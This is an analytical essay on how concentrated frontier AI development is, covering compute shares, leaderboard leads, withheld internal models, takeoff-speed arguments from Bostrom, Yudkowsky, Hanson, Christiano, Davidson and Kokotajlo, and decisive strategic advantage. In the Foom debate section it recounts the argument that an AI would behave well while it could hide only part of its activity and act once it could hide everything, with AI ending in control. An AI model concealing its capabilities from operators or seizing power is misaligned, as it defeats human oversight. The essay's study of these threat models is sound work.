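The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to distort this figure, and Epoch widens its range to allow for error. Press reports that Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 suggest a lower figure, unless Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or its chips were cheaper. But one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which is evidence against a lower figure.

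It is hard to decide how much computing capacity to count toward Google DeepMind's and Meta's frontier AI work. About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Meta's chips serve both its AI laboratory and the systems that rank posts and advertisements. Epoch has no exact rule for separating frontier AI from ordinary business.

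A developer's total capacity also includes the computers that serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between serving users and research, including training, which leaves around 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training, so it was probably less far behind OpenAI in computing used to develop better models than in total capacity.

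### Who has led since 2020

For 2020 and 2022, the best available guide to which developers led is the size of their training runs. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest run of 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3, and the largest of 2022 was Google's Minerva. Size is an imperfect measure of ability, so this shows only that OpenAI and Google were already near the front. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded it.

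The company with the highest Epoch AI score changed nine times between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and June 2026. Anthropic took the lead with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and OpenAI regained it within six weeks. Anthropic led again that summer, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. Google led for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that autumn, and OpenAI regained the lead both times. Anthropic moved ahead with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The September and November 2026 releases add two more changes, for a total of eleven in 44 months, an average of one every four months.

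OpenAI dominated this period more than the number of changes of leader suggests. It held the top score on about 86 per cent of the days from March 2023 to June 2026. Many of the changes may also be due to measurement error. In eight of the first nine, the old leader may still have been ahead, given the error ranges. The exception was in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored almost seven points more than the best earlier model.

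The next table shows how many points each developer was behind first place on the same index, based on the best model it had released by each date.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Google | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | 13 | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| xAI | none listed | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 14 | 20 | 20 |

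The French company Mistral was ahead of Google at the end of 2023 and is now far behind. xAI, founded in 2023, came within a point of first place in July 2025 and had lost most of that ground a year later. Meta was one point behind the leader in July 2024, but its next major release, in April 2025, was more than eleven points behind. Epoch's list has no other Meta model until a much stronger one in April 2026.

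Google's record in 2026 shows that informed observers can badly misjudge a developer's prospects. In January its best model was two points behind OpenAI's on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By early September its best model ranked tenth, and it had still not released the flagship it had promised for June, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The analysis firm SemiAnalysis concluded in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chance of reaching the top again had "dropped to zero", citing staff departures and poor allocation of computing power. But Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index at the end of October.

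SemiAnalysis described real problems, and Google may yet fall back. But a company with a quarter of the world's AI chips can recover from a bad year that a smaller one might not survive. A poor ranking in one month is weak evidence that a developer has left the field, particularly if it still has the money and hardware to return.

### How long today's leaders might last

A simple calculation shows how quickly a group of leaders could change. Suppose each one has an 80 per cent chance per year of staying at the frontier. After three years the chance that a given leader is still there is

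0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so about half of today's leaders would remain. After ten years about 11 per cent would. If the annual chance is 90 per cent instead, about 73 per cent remain after three years and 35 per cent after ten. A modest disagreement about yearly stability therefore becomes a large one if permanent outcomes are a decade away.

The 80 per cent is an assumption, but it is close to the rate in the recent past. At the end of 2023, the five developers with the highest scores in Epoch's list were OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, the Chinese company 01.AI and Google. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still within ten points of first place, Mistral was 20 points behind, and 01.AI had not appeared in the list since March 2024. Three of the five therefore remained leaders after 2.6 years, which implies an annual rate of 0.6^(1/2.6), or about 82 per cent. The rate is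 about 83 per cent for the top eight, which also included Meta and Alibaba, which remained leaders, and Stability AI, which did not.

Those rates are based on very few companies and depend on the chosen cut-off. With a limit of seven points instead of ten, Google would have counted as lost in August 2026 and returned in the autumn. Someone who picked only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2023 would have seen no losses by November 2026. If each company had an independent 80 per cent chance of remaining each year, all three would have remained only about 13 per cent of the time. But those three are easy to pick with hindsight.

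The calculation also treats departure as final, but Meta and Google both returned. If a developer that had dropped out had a 20 per cent chance each year of coming back, about 61 per cent of the original leaders would be at the frontier after three years, and the share would settle at half instead of falling towards zero. A company probably keeps this chance only while it has chips, revenue and researchers. Google and Meta had large businesses outside AI to pay for another attempt.

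The companies' fates are also linked, because a chip shortage, a war or a government decision could remove several of them at once. If half survive on average, that average would then combine futures in which nearly all remain with futures in which nearly none do.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, but a developer can use a model before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time of its release. The release began with a limited set of organisations.

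Even a short delay before release can matter. Astra's training data run to the end of April 2026 and OpenAI released it on 3 September, so the finished model can have existed privately for at most about four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances almost five points in that time, more than twice the gap between the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

A public ranking could put the wrong developer first if developers hold their models back for different lengths of time. Suppose developer A's best public model scores 166 and B's scores 168. If A holds its models back for six months and B for one month, and both improve at 14 points a year, A's best internal model scores about 173 and B's about 169. Outsiders would think B was ahead. They would also underestimate A's lead over companies that can buy only the released version. Delays might differ because one developer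 tests for longer, or decides that its strongest model is too expensive or too dangerous to sell.

Some models are nominally public but not generally available. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published its index in June, Claude Fable 5 led by four points but was unavailable, so the best model anyone could use was the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score was also partly due to Opus 4.8, which answered some of the questions in its place. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it approves.

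No public measure shows how large these internal leads are or whether they have grown. A developer could be far ahead for months without any change in the public rankings. Released models show only the minimum each developer is capable of, so fewer developers may be at the frontier than public scores suggest. There could also be more, if a company or government has trained a strong model and released nothing.

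### Where concentration is rising and where it is falling

Control of hardware is becoming more concentrated. The five large owners' share grew by eight percentage points in less than two years. Among users, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. In May, Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their capacity during 2026 while the world's roughly tripled, which would raise their combined share from about 18 to 24 per cent. Revenue also seems to be getting more concentrated. Anthropic's grew from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gives it more money to rent computing power.

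Released models show no such trend at the very top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together on the Intelligence Index in both January and November. The gap between them widened from two points to four, but that means little because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. When it relaunched the index in October, the new tests alone raised the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

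For a time, concentration was falling when measured by the number of developers within half a year of the leader. Half a year of progress equaled three points on Epoch's index before September 2024 and has equaled seven since, because progress sped up. Only OpenAI qualified at the end of 2023, and Google and Anthropic had joined it by the end of 2025. In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba qualified, but Google no longer did. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of it.

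However, the count is very unstable, because on any given day it depends heavily on which developers released a model that week. In mid-December 2024, five developers were within seven points of the leader. OpenAI then released o1, and by the end of the month no other developer was within seven points of OpenAI. Fable 5.2 raised the top score by five points in November 2026, which could have reduced the count in the same way.

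Ownership of hardware can become more concentrated without the same happening to models, because developers can rent the computing power they lack. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and owned almost none of it, yet by June its model had the highest score. Meta's laboratory had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic, but its best released model in June was 22 points behind Anthropic's. Researchers, methods and management evidently make a large difference at present levels of computing power. But Anthropic's lead still depends partly on contracts with Google and SpaceX, two of its competitors.

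## Takeoff speed and the first project's lead

In 2026, the leading AI developers' best models were at most a few months apart. Whether a lead that short could leave one developer with far more advanced AI than all the others depends on how long takeoff lasts.

Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers have disputed how long takeoff will last, and some doubt that a single project could get far ahead of all the others.

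### Bostrom's argument

In Bostrom's account, takeoff begins when an AI system matches an ordinary adult and ends when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. The speed depends on a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the system / difficulty of improving it

He expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, because a promising project attracts money and researchers. Later, past a point he calls the crossover, the AI would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. In one of his illustrations, a system that doubles its ability every 18 months before the crossover becomes about a thousand times more capable in the 18 months after it.

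He also thought that improvement might suddenly become easier. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, its owners could give it thousands of times more computing power for about a million dollars. If the program could understand what it read, it might absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. He concluded that takeoff would more likely last minutes to years than decades, though he could not rule out a slow one.

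An AI no longer looks able to take off very quickly just by reading the internet or acquiring more hardware. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group post about this part of the book, asked why an AI would not already have read most of the internet by the time it reached human level. Developers now train their models on a large part of the internet, and they already use a great deal of hardware. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so renting all the rest would have multiplied its supply only ninefold. A very short takeoff would therefore have to come mainly from better software.

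Bostrom thinks the number of contenders depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is fast, lasting hours, days or weeks, he thinks it highly unlikely that two projects will go through it at the same time. If it is slow, lasting many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at once, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or a few years, could have either outcome.

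Projects whose takeoffs overlap can still finish far apart. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first reaches the top and speeds down the far side. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a much slower takeoff could produce a single winner.

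### How far apart past projects were

To find out how large a lead is normal, Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The table gives his dates and his estimates of the gap between the first and second countries. The last column shows which of the ten countries he lists was third to succeed.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
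|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | United Kingdom, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
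| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | United Kingdom, 1979 |

The gaps average about 26 months, but three are four months or less and three are at least three years. Their lengths depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb that used fusion in 1953, but Bostrom measures the gap to 1955, when it tested one that got most of its power from fusion. Using the 1953 test instead would cut the gap from 36 months to about nine.

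Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. His dates for six past races also give a rough idea of how many contenders to expect. If each race had been a takeoff lasting one year, three of them would have involved two countries and the other three only one. If each had lasted ten years, five would have involved three countries and the other two.

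All six technologies needed factories, test sites and large state budgets, so the gaps between software projects may be smaller. Bostrom offers one example that needed no such equipment, public-key cryptography. British government cryptographers knew its main ideas by the early 1970s, and academic researchers discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. But the British had kept their work secret, so the academics could not build on it. Software companies also tend to release their work in instalments, which makes it hard to say when one has matched another.

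He expects some gap to remain however quickly knowledge spreads. One project will have better staff or happen on a better idea, and a rival that watches it closely may still need many months to change its approach.

### The comparison as a calculation

A simple formula shows how strongly the outcome depends on the two quantities. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that projects reach the start of takeoff independently and at random times, with an average gap of m between one arrival and the next. If takeoff lasts for a time T, the chance that the first project finishes before any other begins is

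exp(−T/m)

On average, T/m rivals begin in the meantime. The table compares average gaps of three months, which is within the range of recent leads on Epoch AI's index, and 26 months, the average for Bostrom's six races.

| Length of takeoff | Chance the first finishes alone, 3-month gap | Rivals expected | Chance the first finishes alone, 26-month gap | Rivals expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 93% | 0.1 | 99% | less than 0.1 |
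| One month | 72% | 0.3 | 96% | less than 0.1 |
| One year | 2% | 4 | 63% | 0.5 |
| Three years | less than 0.01% | 12 | 25% | 1.4 |

If the first project leads the next by three months, it would probably still be alone at the end of a one-month takeoff, but almost certainly not at the end of a one-year takeoff. Forecasters take both lengths seriously.

The assumption of random arrivals places no limit on the number of projects, so it predicts twelve rivals over three years even if only four companies could build such a system. Bostrom points out that a technological race seldom has more than a few serious competitors.

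Real projects also affect one another. A leader's success can show rivals what is possible and frighten their governments into spending more, so the next project arrives sooner. A leader might instead sabotage its rivals or buy the chips they need. A chip shortage or a government order could delay everyone behind the leader. Chance also matters much less when the follower's position is known. A follower exactly two months behind will arrive after a one-month takeoff has ended, but only two months into a one-year takeoff.

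The formula counts a rival as present from the moment it begins takeoff, even if it cannot catch up. In Bostrom's one-year example, the decisive period is the three months between the crossover and superintelligence. If projects reach the crossover at random with an average gap of three months, the leader has a 37 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence before any rival reaches the crossover, compared with a 2 per cent chance that no rival begins takeoff during the whole year.

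Uncertainty about the length of takeoff also changes the answer. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to last a week or a year, and the average gap between projects is three months. The first project has about a 93 per cent chance of finishing alone if takeoff lasts a week and a 2 per cent chance if it lasts a year, so its overall chance is about 47 per cent. Using the average takeoff length of six months in the formula would give only 13 per cent. A small chance of a very fast takeoff can therefore account for most of the chance that one developer finishes alone.

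### Whether one project could pull away

Bostrom's comparison assumes that a project goes through takeoff largely by its own efforts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this assumption in a long exchange known as the Foom debate ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence). They disagreed about whether progress would be local, with one system improving far faster than the rest of the world, or distributed, with thousands of firms improving together and no system getting far ahead of the economy around it.

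Hanson bases his case on what intelligence is. In a 2014 comment on Bostrom's book, quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he describes intelligence as the name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental tools. He concludes that "there's no one place to improve it", so a project could gain a large lead only by improving thousands of different tools faster than everyone else working on them. In a passage Grace quotes, Hanson recalls that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with another. He thinks getting many details right matters far more for most large systems.

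He also asks why earlier tools for making tools did not lead to runaway improvement. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve themselves.

Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from Bostrom's crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. Almost everything else that makes Google's staff productive comes from outside the company. If Google also organised their thoughts, cooked their meals and drove their cars, and made all of this 10 per cent better, the effect on its own progress might approach 10 per cent. AI developers are closer to the crossover than a search company is, because their models write software and help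 with research. The next section discusses how much that adds to a leader's advantage.

Grace also doubts Bostrom's claim that more effort will bring much faster progress. In the one case she checked, spending on renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several measures of progress continued in almost straight lines. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one technology and researchers may need years to turn money into results. Still, it suggests that a rush of investment into the leading project might shorten takeoff less than Bostrom expected.

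In his comments on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky argues that a small technical step can have an enormous effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He points out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost complete an hour before it did so, and that earlier reactors had produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes were not slower aeroplanes. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may likewise have far less than 95 per cent of the effect.

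Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, but the same brains also let people build nuclear plants. He infers that some small change in design can produce ability across a vast range of subjects. The first project to find such a change in AI might leave the others behind before they knew what it had found, and its lead would grow if its system could also redesign itself.

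He adds that an AI system may have reasons to hide its progress. A system that could conceal 95 per cent of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would behave well and wait. A slightly better one that could conceal everything might act at once. The change would look sudden even if the underlying ability had grown smoothly. In his main scenario, the world economy grows by about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone, which would leave the AI in control rather than any developer.

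Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the world before incredibly powerful ones exist. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, he argues, somebody will have a slightly worse one that brings almost as much economic growth and military power. By the time the strongest system appears, other companies and governments will also have strong ones, so its owner will have to overcome rivals who are nearly as well equipped.

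Christiano counts a takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be very fast by historical standards, and far shorter than the decades Bostrom meant by the same word.

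Christiano responds to the example of chimpanzees by saying that evolution was not trying to make them useful. When a process aims at one thing, other abilities can jump as a side effect. AI developers do try to make their systems useful and will exploit each small gain, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that very general ability can appear after a small change, whatever the process was aiming at.

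He also doubts that weaker AI would have time to transform the economy. If an AI system designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients would get it hardly any sooner, because trials and approvals take up nearly all the time. Regulation and slow adoption can hold world output down while AI improves, so this is a strong objection to a test based on output. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's conclusion about rivals, because an army or a competing laboratory could adopt a powerful system long before the wider economy did.

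Among released models, leads on Epoch AI's index have been small or short-lived, which supports Hanson and Christiano on the size of leads so far. But this is weak evidence about a threshold that no developer has yet reached. Hanson's prediction about leads has held up better than his picture of many separate tools, since a single general model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions.

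Many developers could matter even if takeoff began quickly, provided that progress later stalled. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested, in a remark that Brundage also quotes, that intelligence might hit a wall because the problems get exponentially harder. If that limit were a little above human level, the leader would reach it first and the followers would then catch up.

### Whether a small project could outproduce the world

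Christiano also makes an economic argument against a single winner, in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. A small group with better technology will normally do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its small size. It will usually do best by selling or leasing the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In wartime it may refuse to supply the enemy, but it still has reason to share with allies. Christiano expects such alliances to grow until there are at most a handful of competing factions.

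He then estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to compete with everybody else. That would give it the output of a $10 trillion economy, which he calls a modest fraction of the world total. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He considers a jump of that size conceivable but unlikely.

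The commenter diegocaleiro replied that the requirement was too strong. To dominate the world, a project might need to control only a few strategic sectors, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than the rest of the world created it. Or it could divide its opponents, as the Italian mafia did by running legitimate businesses, controlling part of the police and disrupting cooperation among the rest.

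Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which needs soldiers and expensive equipment. A company that suddenly became very rich would be more likely to lose its property to a state than to rob the world successfully. He did accept one version of the objection, in which AI research suddenly becomes the most valuable activity in the world and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. The change would have to be both fast and unexpected, because otherwise other people would buy into the sector first.

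The number 10,000 is out of date because frontier developers are now much larger. A company with OpenAI's 2025 cloud budget of $16.3 billion would need about a 600-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. But a large company is also easier to notice. Investors, rivals and governments already know that AI research may become extremely valuable, so Christiano's condition of surprise is harder to meet than it was in 2014.

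Diegocaleiro's point about strategic sectors still holds despite the change in budgets. A group doesn't need to produce more food, clothing and furniture than the rest of the world to disable its weapons. The argument then depends on whether AI could give one group superiority in cyberattacks, weapons design or military planning when its opponents' AI was only slightly worse. Christiano thought that a sophisticated AI might do well against a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked close.

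Whether a developer sells its AI or keeps it also matters. Grace notes that the copies of an AI system could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone control, if different people owned them and used them for different ends. A developer that sells its best system to thousands of customers shares some of its power with them, though it could still keep the strongest version for itself.

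### Forecasts of how long takeoff will last

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a detailed takeoff model in January 2023. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Superintelligence would follow 1 to 12 months later.

The model treats AI ability as a function of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson estimated that AI would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute to do all jobs as to do 20 per cent of them, most probably around ten thousand times. In the model, investors pay for larger training runs as AI becomes more impressive, and AI takes over more of the research. He ran the model many times with different values for its 16 main parameters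 and about 50 others.

One of Davidson's sample calculations shows why the last stage is so short. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AI can replace them, the next doubling is 100 times harder and takes 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained such a system could run perhaps 100 million copies of it. If the copies worked perfectly in parallel, they would finish that research in about two weeks. Davidson estimated that the AI's first doubling would take roughly a month.

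Copies may not work well in parallel, and some tasks have to wait for long training runs or new chip factories. The model no longer produces an explosion if its users assume that extra researchers add very little, or that AI can hardly substitute for the remaining human and physical inputs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought these assumptions were hard to reconcile with evidence from ordinary economies, but acknowledged that a hundred million artificial researchers would be an unusual case.

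Davidson's range of 1 to 12 months for the last stage is too wide to narrow down the number of contenders much. With an average gap of three months between projects, the illustrative formula gives the first one a 72 per cent chance of finishing alone if the stage takes one month and a 2 per cent chance if it takes 12.

Davidson's model also predicted human-level AI in the early 2040s, which now looks late. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, reports that computing power and software have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that with newer data, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

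One group made most of the recent forecasts below, so they show how a few people's estimates have changed, not what AI researchers in general believe. The group defines takeoff as starting with an "automated coder", an AI system that can replace a leading project's entire programming staff. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans at virtually every mental task by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

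| Forecast | Stage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, January 2023 | From 20 per cent of jobs to all jobs | About 3 years |
| Davidson, January 2023 | From professional-level AI to superintelligence | 1 to 12 months |
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | From automated coder to superintelligence | 30 per cent chance of under 1 year, 60 per cent of under 3 |
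| Eli Lifland, interview published August 2026 | From automated coder to superintelligence | Median of 2 years, 80 per cent chance of under about 10 |

Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, reached his December figures by raising the model's estimates, which were a 26 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a 43 per cent chance of one shorter than three. He raised them mainly because the model left out AI's help in designing and making chips and in automating the wider economy. He gave the later figures in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

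To apply the formula to these estimates, suppose, again for illustration, that developers reach the automated coder at random times, three months apart on average, and that Lifland's December figures are right. Even if every takeoff shorter than a year were instantaneous, the first developer would have at most about a 31 per cent chance of finishing alone. If those shorter takeoffs were spread evenly between zero and twelve months, the chance would be about 8 per cent. Neither figure is the chance of a single winner, because a developer could still dominate after rivals had begun, as in Bostrom's example.

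Forecasts of when AI will arrive are different from forecasts of how long takeoff will last. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update from the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. Neither change by itself makes takeoff shorter. Subtracting one median date from another also doesn't give the length of takeoff. In the interview, Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that outperforms top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, because both forecasts allow for very long delays.

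Takeoff might even be slower if AI reaches the threshold early. The group's model links early arrival to fast takeoff, since the same favourable assumptions speed up both, but Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. He suggests that if AI reaches the threshold late, developers will have built up vast computing power by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. The model's median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The model does not forecast how long takeoff will last, but its results suggest that very rapid progress does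 not depend on the AI Futures Project's more aggressive assumptions.

The *AI 2027* scenario has a single leading American company, with a Chinese competitor a few months behind. Lifland told AXRP that this partly reflected how things looked in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. He now thinks a close race between companies is more likely, and believes his group could have foreseen it. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more computing power before others did, and its competitors were able to get large amounts too.

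A close race might still end with one company in charge. Lifland expects several developers with similar AI to check one another's power to some extent, but says a government could upset that balance by favouring one of them. If officials used one company's AI all the time and largely followed its chief executive's wishes, that company could probably crush competitors whose models were almost as good.

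## Whether a lead grows or shrinks when AI speeds up research

Bostrom expected a single winner mainly if takeoff was fast. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a takeoff lasting years could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, and he put the chance at 30 per cent or more. He later found that his argument was seriously mistaken about what happens to a lead when everybody speeds up. The mistake has some practical relevance now because Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is speeding up their research.

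### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts starts from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo then asks how far ahead a country would have had to be in the past to defeat everyone else. He borrows the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time, and imagines rating countries' ability to wage war in the same way. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. He concludes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

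If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years. Kokotajlo considers leads of that length fairly common in technology.

In a simple model by Kokotajlo, the leading project can extend its lead over each rival even though the rivals together discover more. He offers the model in response to the usual objection that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Each project makes discoveries, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of ten followers has hoarded 50. The followers have 500 private ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more ideas make discoveries faster, the leader's advantage over each follower will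 grow.

For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo doubts that successful spying would speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since spies would still have to get past people and institutions much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one company, and spies had decades to steal it. As for money, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year when he wrote, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

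In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet". The first company is a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. He equates this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match his 30-year benchmark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. The benchmark is also based on countries with armies, and Christiano accepted the conclusion for major powers but doubted it for companies.

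### The mistake about time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he had confused the number of hoarded ideas separating the leader from the follower with the clock-time lead, which is the gap between them in time. His model shows the lead in ideas growing, but his argument needed the clock-time lead to last.

He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they gain speed, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. The comparison assumes that the projects share nothing and that each makes progress entirely by its own efforts.

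Now suppose that the leader discovers only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research, which helps its follower equally. For example, if the leader is 120 ideas ahead and the follower gains 10 ideas a month, the lead is 12 months. If public research then speeds up until the follower gains 100 ideas a month, the lead shrinks to six weeks, even if the leader is by then 150 ideas ahead.

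Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Some forces help the leader. Success attracts investors and skilled staff, a popular product brings in more data, and a large company can lobby for rules that hold back newcomers. He thinks these forces would have to be very strong to offset the effect of shared progress. The leader also gives up income if it refuses to sell its inventions.

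Readers of the review raised two points that partly support the original argument. One suggested that if research speeds up and spying does not, a project can collect many more secrets before the first one leaks. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the shrinking of leads in clock time. Another asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and said he had assumed that it depended on time and that the time needed would fall as progress sped up.

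He still thinks that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. No one measures that share, but computing power is a very rough guide. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 28 per cent of the computing power of the five largest developers. Some of that capacity served customers rather than research, and researchers outside the five also make discoveries.

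### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

A lead of a few months can be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is more capable by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every six months, a developer with a three-month lead is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the developer behind it. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

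If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a follower who stays a fixed time behind the leader always has the same fraction of the leader's capability, although the absolute gap between them grows. With a doubling time of six months, for example, a follower three months behind has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability in both the first year and the tenth.

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. More and more doublings then fit into three months. In the table below, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before it. The follower is always three months behind.

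| Months since the start | Time the next doubling takes | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3 months | 1.7 |
| 15 | 6 weeks | 2.5 |
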